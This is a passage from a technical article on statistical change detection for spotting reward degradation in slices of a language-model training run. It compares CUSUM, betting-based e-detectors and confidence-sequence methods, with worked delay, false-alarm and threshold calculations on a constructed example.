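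Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forgetting Is Everywhere* that a model can lose knowledge without an immediate change in performance, and that new learning can improve an old task while other knowledge disappears. Any monitor based on scores can therefore miss forgetting. For example, if half of slice A's prompts gain 0.10 and the other half lose 0.10, the slice's mean doesn't change.

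### Combining baselines

The table shows how the main baselines would respond to seven constructed events, ignoring noise. The forecast is a straight line that is fitted once and then held fixed. The older copy is the last checkpoint that someone accepted, and the current scorer scores its answers to the current prompts. The earlier runs had no unplanned changes to the prompts or the judge.

| Event | Correct response | Other slices | Forecast | Best level so far | Older copy | Earlier runs |
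|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice A drops by 0.10 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Slice A slowly loses 0.10 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| All slices fall together | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Harder prompts enter slice A | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| The judge becomes stricter on every slice | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
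| Slice A levels off as it should, others still rise | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Slice A levels off too low, others still rise | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

Comparing a slice with the older copy gives the wrong result in only one case, but running that copy at every step takes a lot of compute. Comparing it with the other slices or with its best level so far takes no extra compute, and these two comparisons are wrong in different cases. A monitor could use both and raise an alarm only when both detectors are above their thresholds. This would prevent the false alarms caused by a stricter judge and by a healthy plateau, and slice A's drop would still trigger an alarm after about 24 steps.

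The pair of comparisons misses a fall in all slices at once, so the overall mean needs its own detector. Harder prompts still cause false alarms, which the difficulty adjustment can prevent if the difficulty estimates are good. If the estimates are poor, someone can check an alarm by running the older copy of the model on the same prompts before stopping the run.

The remaining case is a slice that levels off too low. Comparing it with earlier runs can reveal the problem, but a team using a recipe for the first time has no earlier runs to compare with, and the slice's reward stream looks the same as that of a slice that has learned all it can.

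## How does detection delay trade against false alarms?

Raising a detector's threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes. With CUSUM, this is usually a good trade. In the constructed example, making false alarms ten times rarer delays the detection of slice A's drop by only about eight steps.

### Measuring false alarms and delay

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length (ARL), the expected time until one occurs. Delay is harder to define because it depends on when the change happens and on the value of the test statistic at that moment. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes two standard definitions. Lorden's takes the worst case over both the time of the change and the data before it. Pollak's also takes the worst case over the time of the change, but averages over the earlier data, given that no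 false alarm has occurred.

For CUSUM, both definitions give the same worst case. The statistic can't go below zero, so the expected delay is longest when the change happens while the statistic is at zero, as it is at the start of monitoring. If the reward in slice A drops later, noise will often have raised the statistic a little already, and the expected delay is one or two steps shorter.

CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay, but another detector can be faster in a typical case. Halme and Koivunen tested four detectors, all set to an ARL of 1,000, on a simulated shift of half a standard deviation. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change times instead of taking the largest, was faster than CUSUM when the change came later. A team that expects reward to fall late in a run might prefer it.

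### Why delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL

Wang and Xie explain the trade-off by treating CUSUM as a series of climbs from zero. Each climb ends either in a reset to zero or in an alarm at the threshold a, measured in units of log-likelihood ratio. When nothing has changed, a climb reaches a with probability at most e^(−a), so the average run length (ARL) is at least e^a. After a change, the statistic rises by an average of I per step. Adding 1 to the threshold therefore multiplies the ARL by about 2.7 but lengthens the delay by only 1/I steps.

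Lorden proved that no detector can escape this relationship when false alarms are very rare. If the ARL is at least γ, the worst-case delay satisfies

delay ≥ (log γ / I) × (1 + o(1))

where the last factor approaches 1 as γ grows. The rate I is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the change. It equals the average of z = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) over data from after the change, or the average evidence for the change that each new value provides.

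For a normal distribution whose mean falls by d, the earlier formula was z = (d/σ²) × (m₀ − x − d/2). After the fall, x averages m₀ − d, so

I = d² / (2σ²) = 0.10² / (2 × 0.13²) ≈ 0.296

for slice A. A fall half as large provides a quarter of the evidence per step. Doubling the noise has the same effect, which is why slices with few prompts are slow to monitor.

The same ratio appears in an older problem, Wald's sequential test between two fixed hypotheses. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the test needs about log(1/α) / I observations to accept a true alternative when the false-positive rate α is small. Lai showed in 1981 that this also holds for dependent data if the average log-likelihood ratio converges quickly enough. This matters for rewards because successive steps aren't independent.

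### Siegmund's approximations

Lorden's bound describes the limit of very long ARLs. For practical settings, Siegmund's approximations are more accurate and still fit on one line. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, state them with all quantities in standard deviations. Let K = k/σ, H = h/σ, δ = d/σ and B = H + 1.166. Then

ARL = (e^(2KB) − 2KB − 1) / (2K²)

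delay = (e^(−2ΔB) + 2ΔB − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ = δ − K

If Δ is zero, the delay is B². The statistic moves in jumps and usually overshoots its limits, which the added 1.166 corrects for.

For slice A with k = 0.05 and h = 1.20, K and Δ are both 0.385, B is 10.4 and 2KB is 8.00. The ARL is (2,981 − 9) / 0.296, or about 10,000 steps. The delay is (8.00 − 1) / 0.296, or about 24 steps. The next table repeats the calculation for other ARLs and compares the results with the first-order formula, log(ARL) / I.

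| ARL | Threshold h | Delay, Siegmund | Delay, first-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 16 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 1.20 | 24 | 31 |
| 100,000 | 1.59 | 31 | 39 |

The lower bound on detection delay holds only as the ARL goes to infinity, so CUSUM's shorter delay here does not contradict it. The first-order formula gives a delay of 31 steps at an ARL of 10,000 because it uses a threshold of a = log(10,000) = 9.21. That threshold guarantees the ARL but is higher than necessary, because the guarantee is derived as if every climb from zero lasted one step, and many last longer. On slice A, a threshold of 9.21 corresponds to h = 1.56, which gives an ARL of about 83,000 by Siegmund's formula. An ARL of 10,000 needs only a = 7.1.

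Leaving out negligible terms, Siegmund's formulas combine into

delay ≈ (log ARL + log I − 1) / I = (9.21 − 1.22 − 1) / 0.296 ≈ 24

The term log I corrects the ARL. The 1 comes from resets after the drop, which lift the statistic by about one unit of evidence on average. Neither correction grows with the ARL, so the gap of seven or eight steps becomes a smaller share of the total as false alarms become rarer.

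The approximations come close to the published values for the textbook CUSUM with K = 0.5 and H = 5, testing in both directions. They give an ARL of 469, compared with the published 465, and a delay of 10.3 for a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 10.38. R Documentation's *xcusum.arl* describes a function that can replace the approximations by computing these averages numerically for normal data.

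Assuming that steps are independent causes a bigger error. In the earlier example with correlated steps, the threshold of 1.20 gave an ARL of only about 100. Raising the threshold enough to restore an ARL of 10,000 increases the delay from 24 steps to about 60.

### False alarms in a run of fixed length

An ARL of 10,000 steps sounds safe for a run of 2,000, but a false alarm can come long before the average. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, proved that for high thresholds the time to a false alarm is close to exponential. The chance of a false alarm is then nearly the same at every step, however long the run has gone without one. In m steps it is about

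1 − (1 − 1/ARL)^m

With an ARL of 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 2,000-step run is 18%. Reducing it to 5% requires an ARL of about 39,000. This means raising the threshold h to 1.43, which increases the detection delay from 24 steps to 28.

Pollak and Tartakovsky simulated 100,000 runs of CUSUM at each of several thresholds, on data with no change. At one threshold, the mean time to a false alarm was 121.23 observations and the standard deviation was 119.73. The two are nearly equal, as they would be if the times followed an exponential distribution.

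Statisticians usually constrain the ARL instead of the probability of any false alarm because they assume monitoring never ends. *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) points out that under endless monitoring, CUSUM will almost surely raise a false alarm eventually, so we can limit only the rate of false alarms. A training run ends, so the probability of a false alarm over the whole run is more informative than the ARL.

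The ARL can also mislead when the baseline is an estimate, because any error in the estimate lasts for the whole run. Suppose slice A's baseline is 0.02 too high in half of all runs and 0.02 too low in the other half. With k = 0.05 and h = 1.20, the ARL is about 1,100 when the baseline is too high and 126,000 when it is too low. The average is about 63,000, which would imply a 3% chance of a false alarm in 2,000 steps. The actual chance is 84% when the baseline is too high and under 2% when it is too low, or about 43% overall.

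*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) replaces both of the usual measures. It limits the probability of a false alarm within a fixed period, and it replaces average delay with latency, a number of steps that the delay exceeds only with a chosen small probability. For slice A with h = 1.20, if that probability is 5%, the latency is about 45 steps, nearly twice the average delay. A team deciding how often to save checkpoints would need this larger figure, since it has to return to a policy from before the drop even when the alarm comes late. Huang and Veeravalli derive a lower limit on latency and give detectors whose latency grows with the length of the period at the best possible rate.

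### When the fall is gradual

The delays so far are for a sudden drop of 0.10 in slice A's reward. If the reward instead falls by 0.001 a step from a known level of 0.60, the shortfall is at most k for the first 50 steps, so CUSUM's average increment is zero or negative. Without noise, the statistic then takes another 49 steps to reach 1.20. The alarm comes after about 100 steps, when the slice has lost 0.10.

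Noise tends to make the alarm earlier, because the statistic can rise by chance while its average increment is still close to zero. For the steeper of two comparable slopes in Gan's figures, a noise-free calculation puts the alarm at 65 observations, but the true average is 52. A similar reduction for slice A would put the alarm at around 80 steps, after a loss of about 0.08.

A delay of 80 steps does less harm than its length suggests, because the shortfall is small for most of those steps. If damage is the shortfall summed over all steps before the alarm, the gradual fall causes 0.001 × 80² / 2 = 3.2 units of damage and the sudden one causes 24 × 0.10 = 2.4. However, the gradual fall is still continuing when the alarm comes.

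A detector designed for growing changes gains little over ordinary CUSUM. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) presents a CUSUM whose post-change distribution depends on the time since the change began. Setting its threshold to log γ guarantees an ARL of at least γ, as with ordinary CUSUM. With the correct slope, a threshold of 7.1 and no noise, it would raise an alarm on slice A after about 90 steps, compared with 99 for ordinary CUSUM. The gain is small because the early part of a slow fall contains very little evidence for any detector to use. The first 50 steps provide only 1.3 units, while 50 steps after the sudden drop would provide almost 15.

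### When k is wrong

Nobody knows in advance how large a fall will be, so the table shows three choices of k, each with a threshold that gives slice A an ARL of 10,000. The last column shows how that ARL changes if the baseline is 0.02 too high.

| k | Fall it is best for | h | Delay for a fall of 0.05 | Delay for 0.10 | Delay for 0.20 | ARL with the baseline 0.02 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
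| 0.025 | 0.05 | 2.08 | 76 | 28 | 13 | 480 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 108 | 24 | 9 | 1,100 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 350 | 37 | 7 | 2,400 |

If the baseline is right, setting k too low delays detection less than setting it too high. For a fall of 0.10, halving k from 0.05 to 0.025 adds four steps to the delay, while doubling it to 0.10 adds 13. With k at 0.10, the test can barely detect a fall of 0.05, which is only half the tolerance.

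The last column gives a reason to avoid a small k. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) notes that the ARL grows exponentially with the threshold because the statistic tends to fall before a change. A baseline that is too high weakens this tendency, which is already weak when k is small. For a learning policy, whose baseline is always a prediction, the resulting false alarms could easily matter more than a few steps of delay. A small k also means a small tolerance, so the monitor would report drops in reward that nobody intends to act on.

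### Choosing the threshold from costs

The best ARL for a run depends on the costs of false and late alarms. Industrial engineers have weighed these costs when designing control charts since the 1950s. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use a widely adopted model by Lorenzen and Vance, which includes the costs of false alarms, sampling and each hour of faulty production. In their hypothetical yogurt factory, doubling the cost of investigating a false alarm from $50 to $100 raised the threshold of the cheapest design from 4.19 to 4.79 standard deviations. When they doubled the hourly cost of faulty production instead, the threshold hardly changed, but the cheapest design used more frequent sampling. A training run usually produces only one reward average per step, so the threshold is the main setting left to adjust.

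Wang and Xie mention a simpler objective, minimising −ARL + λ × delay for some weight λ. It can't be used to choose a threshold for CUSUM, because delay grows only with the logarithm of the ARL. Once the threshold is high enough, raising it further always lowers the objective.

Counting the expected number of false alarms fixes this. For a run of T steps, let F be the cost of a false alarm, q the expected number of real falls, and c the cost of each step trained between a fall and its alarm. The part of the cost that depends on the threshold is

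F × T / ARL + q × c × delay

Since delay grows by about 1/I for each unit of log ARL, the cost is lowest at

ARL = F × T × I / (q × c)

The constructed example uses invented losses, measured in training steps. Each false alarm loses the equivalent of 5 steps to a review and 10 to a pause. A quarter of false alarms also lead to an unnecessary rollback of 40 steps, which adds 10 on average, so F = 25. After a true alarm, the team returns to a checkpoint from just before the drop and loses every step since then, so c = 1. The run lasts 2,000 steps and has a 50% chance of one real drop in slice A. The best ARL is 25 × 2,000 × 0.296 / 0.5, or about 30,000.

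| ARL | h | Chance of a false alarm | Cost of false alarms | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 86% | 50.0 | 8.0 | 58.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.20 | 18% | 5.0 | 11.8 | 16.8 |
| 30,000 | 1.39 | 6% | 1.7 | 13.7 | 15.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.59 | 2% | 0.5 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

The threshold of 1.20 used so far adds only 1.5 steps to the total loss compared with the best threshold. An ARL about three times too long adds even less, but one 30 times too short nearly quadruples the total. When the losses from delay and false alarms are uncertain, it is therefore safer to set the threshold too high than too low. This assumes that slice A's drop is the kind that matters and that k suits it.

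Rough estimates of the harm from late detection and false alarms are enough, because h depends on their logarithms. If each late step did five times as much harm, perhaps because slice A tested for dangerous behaviour, the best ARL would fall to about 5,900, the threshold to 1.11 and the delay to 22 steps. A team that could repair slice A with a little extra training, without rolling back the whole run, would have a much smaller c and should wait for stronger evidence. Monitoring many slices is another reason for higher thresholds, since each slice adds its own false alarms.

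The calculation also assumes that each step of delay does the same damage. Damage might instead compound, for example if the run uses the policy's own outputs as new training data. Halme and Koivunen describe Poor's result that, when the penalty grows by a factor β with each step of delay, the best detector is a CUSUM that adds log β to every increment. If the damage to slice A grew by 5% a step, the extra term would be 0.049 in units of log-likelihood ratio, which is nearly the same as lowering k from 0.05 to 0.042. The threshold would then have to rise to keep the same ARL.

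## Can false alarms be limited without assuming how rewards are distributed?

Yes, if the rewards have known limits and the relative baseline is right. The average run lengths (ARLs) in the previous section were calculated by assuming independent, normally distributed step means with a known standard deviation, and a learning policy can break all of these assumptions. A detector built from bets needs an assumption about the expected reward at each step, but not about the shape of the reward distribution.

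### Betting that the slice has fallen

Let D_t be the slice's mean reward at step t minus its relative baseline, so D_t is negative when the slice is behind. Let e be the tolerance. The null hypothesis, "no degradation", is

E[D_t | past] ≥ −e at every step t

The past includes every update before step t, so it determines the current policy. The conditional mean is therefore how far the current policy's reward is above or below the baseline, averaged over the prompts and rollouts that step t might produce. Under the null hypothesis, this mean is never less than −e.

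Now imagine a gambler who bets at every step that the slice has fallen by more than e. Each dollar staked at step t turns into

L_t = 1 + c(−e − D_t)

dollars. The number c sets the size of the bet, and the gambler has to choose it before seeing the rewards for that step. In the constructed example, slice A has a baseline of 0.60 and e is 0.05. With c = 2, a mean reward of 0.45 turns a dollar into $1.20, and a mean reward of 0.70 turns it into $0.70.

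The gambler can't lose more than the stake, so L_t must not be negative. If D_t can't exceed some value D_max, then L_t is at least 1 − c(e + D_max), which is not negative for any c up to 1/(e + D_max). Slice A's reward can't exceed 1, so D_t is at most 0.40 and c can be at most 1/(0.05 + 0.40), or about 2.2.

Since c is already fixed, the average payout given the past is

E[L_t | past] = 1 + c(−e − E[D_t | past])

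Under the null hypothesis E[D_t | past] is at least −e, so the bracket is at most zero and

E[L_t | past] ≤ 1

On average, the gambler can't profit from a healthy slice. This depends only on the conditional mean of D_t, so the spread and shape of its distribution can change at every step as the policy learns.

The gambler doesn't know when a fall will begin, so they add one new dollar at each step and stake everything they have. Their total wealth is the detector's statistic:

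M_t = L_t(M_(t−1) + 1), with M_0 = 0 and an alarm when M_t ≥ γ

The table applies this to the six steps used earlier for CUSUM, with c = 2. On a slice that exactly keeps up with its baseline, L averages 0.90 and M settles at an average of 9, because 0.90 × (9 + 1) = 9, so the calculation starts from M = 9 after step 298. The drop begins at step 301.

| Step | Mean reward | D | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
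| 299 | 0.52 | −0.08 | 1.06 | 10.60 |
| 300 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.70 | 8.12 |
| 301 | 0.47 | −0.13 | 1.16 | 10.58 |
| 302 | 0.58 | −0.02 | 0.94 | 10.88 |
| 303 | 0.34 | −0.26 | 1.42 | 16.88 |
| 304 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 17.88 |

CUSUM added the shortfall −e − D_t at each of these steps. The betting detector instead multiplies its wealth by a factor based on that shortfall.

### Why the threshold guarantees the ARL

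At step t the past already determines M_(t−1), so under the null hypothesis

E[M_t | past] = (M_(t−1) + 1) × E[L_t | past] ≤ M_(t−1) + 1

The gambler's wealth therefore grows by at most one dollar a step on average, which is the dollar they add. This remains true if they stop at the first alarm, at step τ, or at step n if no alarm has come by then. Their expected wealth on stopping is at most the expected number of steps played. They have at least γ dollars if an alarm has occurred and at least zero otherwise, so

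γ × P(τ ≤ n) ≤ E[min(τ, n)]

As n grows, the right side approaches the ARL. If an alarm is certain to come eventually, the probability on the left approaches 1, so the ARL is at least γ. If an alarm might never come, the ARL is infinite.

The same inequality limits the chance of a false alarm within n steps to at most n/γ, because its right side can't exceed n. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives this bound along with the one on the ARL. With γ = 10,000, a run of 2,000 steps has at most a 20% chance of a false alarm, and lowering that limit to 5% requires γ = 40,000. These figures are close to the ones for CUSUM, but they don't require the noise to be normal or independent.

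Correlation can still be a problem, because the null hypothesis has to hold at every step given the steps before it. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring steps is 0.5 and the long-run average of D_t is zero. After a step 0.13 below the baseline, the expected D_t for the next step is −0.065, which is outside the tolerance of 0.05. With normal noise of slice A's size, the expected value would fall below −0.05 at about 22% of steps, so the guarantee would no longer apply. If the correlation comes from real dips in the policy, the alarm reflects a real, though possibly temporary, change, whereas correlation from reused rollouts may trigger an alarm on noise.

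### E-detectors

The betting statistic is an example of an e-detector, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, define as a nonnegative statistic M with

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ when nothing has changed. A stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only the data so far. Their general construction starts a new test of the null hypothesis at each step and combines the evidence from all the tests. Adding the evidence gives a version of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which is the one used above. Taking the largest amount gives a version of CUSUM, M_t = L_t × max(M_(t−1), 1). The sum is never smaller than the maximum, so at the same threshold it raises an alarm at least as early, with the same guaranteed ARL. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the distribution changes over time even without a fault, as it does during training.

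They demonstrate both versions on eight seasons of Cleveland Cavaliers basketball games. Each observation is the team's winning or losing margin, which they assume never exceeds 80 points. The null hypothesis is that the expected margin, given the earlier games, is −1 or lower, and they aim to detect an improvement to at least +1. Injuries and form can change the expected margin from game to game without violating the null hypothesis. With a threshold of 1,000, the sum raised an alarm in March 2015, during LeBron James's first season back with the team, and the maximum raised one in February 2016.

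This example is a useful illustration, but it is weak evidence that the method works well, because the researchers already knew when the team had improved. The guarantee is also fairly loose here. Those seasons had roughly 650 games, so the n/γ bound allows up to about a 65% chance of a false alarm.

A simulation in the same paper gives a better comparison. The data are independent zeros and ones whose mean rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the target ARL is 500. CUSUM, given the true new mean and an exact threshold, had a worst average delay of 91.3 observations. The figure was 123.7 for a generalised likelihood ratio detector, which had to estimate the new mean. The betting detector was given only that the new mean was between 0.51 and 0.99, and it used the guaranteed threshold without calibration. Its delays were still competitive, and were shorter than CUSUM's when the change came late. However,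 the simulation doesn't test the main advantage of e-detectors, because the data before the change are independent and have a constant mean.

### Choosing the size of the bet

Large bets make the detector catch large falls sooner but miss small ones. With c = 2 and slice A's noise, M doesn't trend upward after a fall of 0.06, even though that fall exceeds the tolerance. Each bet returns $1.02 per dollar on average, but returns multiply, so a long series of bets typically loses money. A c of about 0.6 would work better for a fall of this size.

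Shin and colleagues deal with this by running several detectors with different bet sizes and averaging their statistics. The average is still an e-detector, so the threshold and the guarantee stay the same. Taking the largest statistic instead would generally invalidate the guarantee. For the basketball margins, their procedure averages 190 detectors, which still takes little computation with only one number per game.

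Averaging slows detection somewhat. With five equally weighted detectors, the average reaches γ no later than when any one of them reaches 5γ. If the best detector is the one with c = 2, averaging adds at most about 25 steps to slice A's delay.

### What the guarantee costs in delay

The speed of a betting detector depends on g, the average growth of the logarithm of wealth after the drop. This growth plays the same role as the evidence per step in CUSUM. The table compares delays for slice A's drop from 0.60 to 0.50 in the worst case, where each statistic is at zero when the drop happens. The delays for the betting detectors are approximate.

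| Detector | What gives an ARL of about 10,000 or more | Evidence per step | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, k = 0.05 | Mean reward of exactly 0.60, with independent normal noise of known size | 0.30 | 24 steps |
| Betting, e = 0, c = 2.5 | Expected reward never below 0.60 | 0.18 | About 40 steps |
| Betting, e = 0.05, c = 2 | Expected reward never below 0.55 | 0.064 | About 100 steps |

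Dropping the assumptions about the noise adds about 16 steps. The tolerance adds about 60, because the detector then has to distinguish 0.50 from 0.55 instead of from 0.60.

The last detector is slower because it offers protection that CUSUM doesn't. If slice A settled at 0.55, CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 108 steps on average, while the betting detector with e = 0.05 would still have an ARL of at least 10,000. If the slice stayed at 0.60, the betting detector's ARL would be far longer. A team could therefore use resampled rewards from healthy runs to set a lower threshold, but it would then be assuming that the next run's rewards behave like the old ones.

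Shin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the worst-case delay when the observations after the change are independent and identically distributed:

delay ≤ log γ / g + v / g² + 1

where v is the variance of log L after the fall. For the last row of the table, this gives about 160 steps. The actual delay is shorter because the bound counts only the dollar staked when the fall begins, while the detector adds up the winnings from all of them.

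Large falls also take longer to detect than with CUSUM, because the limit on c prevents the gambler from betting more. If slice A fell from 0.60 to 0.20, each dollar would grow by a factor of about 1.7 a step, and the alarm would take about 16 steps instead of four.

This limit depends on how the monitor computes the baseline. In the constructed example, the baseline is fixed before the rewards arrive. If D_t instead used the other slices' mean reward from the same step, which can range from 0 to 1, D_t could reach 1.10, because slice A normally trails by 0.10. The largest safe c would fall to about 0.87, and the delay would rise to about 160 steps. Using the other slices' rewards from earlier steps avoids most of this added delay.

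### When the normal level is unknown

Slice A might normally trail the other slices by an unknown constant amount. Saha and Ramdas's detector avoids estimating this amount from a reference period by considering every distribution the stream might have without drift. It accumulates evidence against each candidate and uses the smallest total as its statistic, so an alarm means that no single candidate fits the whole stream. The bounds on the ARL and on false alarms within n steps are the same as before.

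This method doesn't suit slice A's raw rewards, because in Saha and Ramdas's main setting "no change" means all observations are independent draws from one distribution. The method could work on the gap between slices if that gap is expected to stay constant. In their example for data between 0 and 1, the underlying bets are fair whenever the conditional mean stays at the candidate value, so the noise may vary. The detector detects changes in either direction, so someone has to check whether the slice got worse or better relative to the others.

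A second approach uses a 95% confidence sequence, which gives an interval at every step, with a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true mean. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the mean only at one sample size chosen in advance. A monitor can check a confidence sequence after each step without inflating the error rate, but the intervals are wider than ordinary ones.

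In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) compute one confidence sequence forward from the start of the data and another backward from the latest observation. If the mean has changed, the forward sequence narrows around the old mean and the backward one around the new mean. The detector raises an alarm when the two sequences no longer overlap. If each sequence has an error probability of at most α, the ARL is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2, so an ARL of 10,000 requires an α of about 0.00005.

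In one of their simulations, the mean of normal data with standard deviation 1 rises by 0.4 after 800 observations. In the trial they plot, the alarm came at observation 1,264, a delay of 464. Their formula for normal data implies a delay of about 150 steps for slice A's drop, ignoring noise, if the slice had been level for 300 steps beforehand. CUSUM takes 24 steps, but it starts with the correct normal level. Shekhar and Ramdas also estimate the time of the change as the point where the two sequences are furthest apart. They don't prove this estimate is accurate, but it worked well in their simulations and could help a team choose a checkpoint from before the drop.

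The guarantee assumes a constant mean before the change, so this method too needs a difference from a baseline instead of raw reward.

### Harmful and benign shifts

The tolerance separates changes that someone would act on from changes they would ignore. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, study this distinction for models in use. They argue that a change in the data should cause an alarm only if it makes the model noticeably worse. Their null hypothesis is

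risk on new data ≤ risk on original data + tolerance

where risk is the expected loss, such as the error rate. They compute an upper confidence limit for the original risk from a fixed sample, and a lower confidence sequence for the new risk. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit for the new data exceeds the upper limit for the original data by more than the tolerance. If the two limits have error probabilities that add up to δ, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ.

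One of their experiments used a small network trained on clean images of handwritten digits. They fed it distorted images in batches of 50 and tested for a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate, repeating each condition 50 times. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently caused alarms. Motion blur and zigzag lines across the image were often benign for the network, although a person would probably consider them worse than a shift. In a second experiment, on photographs with three levels of added fog, only the thickest fog consistently worsened performance by more than the tolerated 5 percentage points.

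These results support measuring the outcome directly instead of testing whether the inputs look different. The same reasoning applies to a training run, where the policy's answers to a slice may get shorter or change in style without getting worse. But the experiments used a fixed model, so the baseline never had to change.

When the data keep drifting, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running risk, the average expected loss over all data so far. In a simulation where the mix of classes changed every 200 examples, this test consistently detected the harmful increase in risk. On a long training run, however, averaging over the whole history would delay the alarm. Slice A's average D_t would take 300 steps after the drop to reach −0.05, even without noise. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe Lorden's remedy, which starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of them rejects the null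 hypothesis. Shin and colleagues show that this is a special case of an e-detector. It is inefficient because a test contributes nothing until it has enough evidence to reject by itself.

Their upper confidence limit also accounts for error in the baseline, which can slow detection. For the 50-step reference period considered earlier, a one-sided 95% limit adds 0.03 to the tolerance of 0.05, so slice A's drop of 0.10 would exceed the total by only 0.02 and take hundreds of steps to detect. Using the baseline estimate without the extra 0.03 is faster and still limits false alarms for a slice that exactly keeps up with the others, unless the estimate is off by more than 0.05. But a slice with a benign fall of 0.04 could then cause false alarms if the estimate was off by only 0.02.

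### Gradual changes that become significant

A fixed tolerance also defines degradation clearly when the mean never stays constant. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (Bastian and Dette, 2025) tests whether the mean ever moves more than Δ away from its average over an earlier period. The test compares that average with the averages of later windows of many lengths and corrects for the number of comparisons. Short windows can detect large, brief deviations, and long windows can detect small deviations that last.

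In simulations with a tolerance of 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and 500 independent errors, their better test rejected the null hypothesis in 1.5% of cases when the largest deviation was exactly 1. The rejection rate rose to 14% when the largest deviation exceeded the tolerance by 0.13, 74% when it did so by 0.29 and 99% by 0.45. So the test usually misses a fall only slightly beyond the tolerance, even with the complete record. When each error depended on the previous one, the false-positive rate rose to 5.9%, slightly above the intended 5%.

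Their method can also report how large a deviation the data support, so the user doesn't have to choose a tolerance in advance. The user increases Δ until the test no longer rejects. For July minimum temperatures in Melbourne, compared with the average up to 1950, this value was 1.52°C, and for Hobart it was 0.17°C. A team could do the same with a slice's log and report that the slice's reward had fallen by at least a certain amount, which would be more useful for deciding on a repair than the alarm alone.

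Bastian and Dette's test is retrospective and looks for deviations in both directions. Its error rate is guaranteed only in the limit of long series. It is therefore better suited to reviewing a run than to monitoring one. If the policy is still learning, the test should use D_t instead of the raw reward.

### When the baseline is wrong

Every guarantee in this section about degradation depends on the baseline. Suppose slice A is healthy and levels off at 0.60, but the other slices keep improving and push its baseline up to 0.70. The expected D_t is now −0.10, the same as after the real drop, and the betting detector raises an alarm after about 100 steps. The null hypothesis is false, so the bound on the ARL doesn't apply. Raising γ from 10,000 to 40,000 would delay this alarm by only about 22 steps.

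A baseline that is too high by less than the tolerance e is harmless for a slice that is otherwise on track, because the null hypothesis still holds. This is a good reason to allow some tolerance even if every real fall matters. But baseline error leaves less tolerance for benign falls, which are then more likely to cause alarms.

A baseline that is too low causes the opposite problem. With the 50-step moving average described earlier and e = 0.05, the null hypothesis is true throughout slice A's slow decline, so the guarantee against false alarms makes the detector unlikely ever to report the decline.

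The betting statistic is a partial check on whether the baseline is too high. On stretches of training someone has independently judged healthy, M should average no more than the number of steps since monitoring began, and about 9 with slice A's settings. If M repeatedly climbs well above that, the baseline probably needs correcting before anyone relies on the alarms.

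## How can drift be found in slices with few samples per step?

A slice's rollout count overstates how much information it carries, because rollouts for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If any two of a prompt's n rollouts have correlation ρ, their effective sample size, meaning the number of independent rollouts that would carry as much information, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the constructed example ρ is 0.5, so the 8 rollouts for a prompt are equivalent to 8/4.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Slice A has 8 prompts a step, so its 64 rollouts are equivalent to about 14.2 independent ones. A reward of 0 or 1 with a mean of 0.60 has a variance of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The standard deviation of the slice's step mean is therefore √(0.24/14.2), or about 0.13, the value used in earlier sections.

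A correlation of ρ = 0.5 is realistic, at least for finished models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguished noise caused by a model's varying answers to the same question from noise caused by differences in difficulty between questions. On many benchmarks, the success rates of individual questions roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's overall accuracy. Its variance is p(1 − p)/2, half the total variance of a single answer, which implies ρ = 0.5. A policy in training may differ. If its answers to a prompt vary less, ρ is higher, and at ρ = 0.8 the 8 rollouts provide only as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

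Treating correlated rollouts as independent makes the threshold too low. An engineer who did this for slice A's 64 rollouts would calculate a standard deviation of 0.061. For an ARL of 10,000 steps with k = 0.05, Siegmund's approximations would then give a threshold of about 0.28 instead of 1.20. With the true noise, the ARL at the lower threshold is about 33 steps, so a healthy run of 2,000 steps would produce around 60 false alarms.

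Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for the same problem in benchmark scores. The formula, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) states it, is

SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

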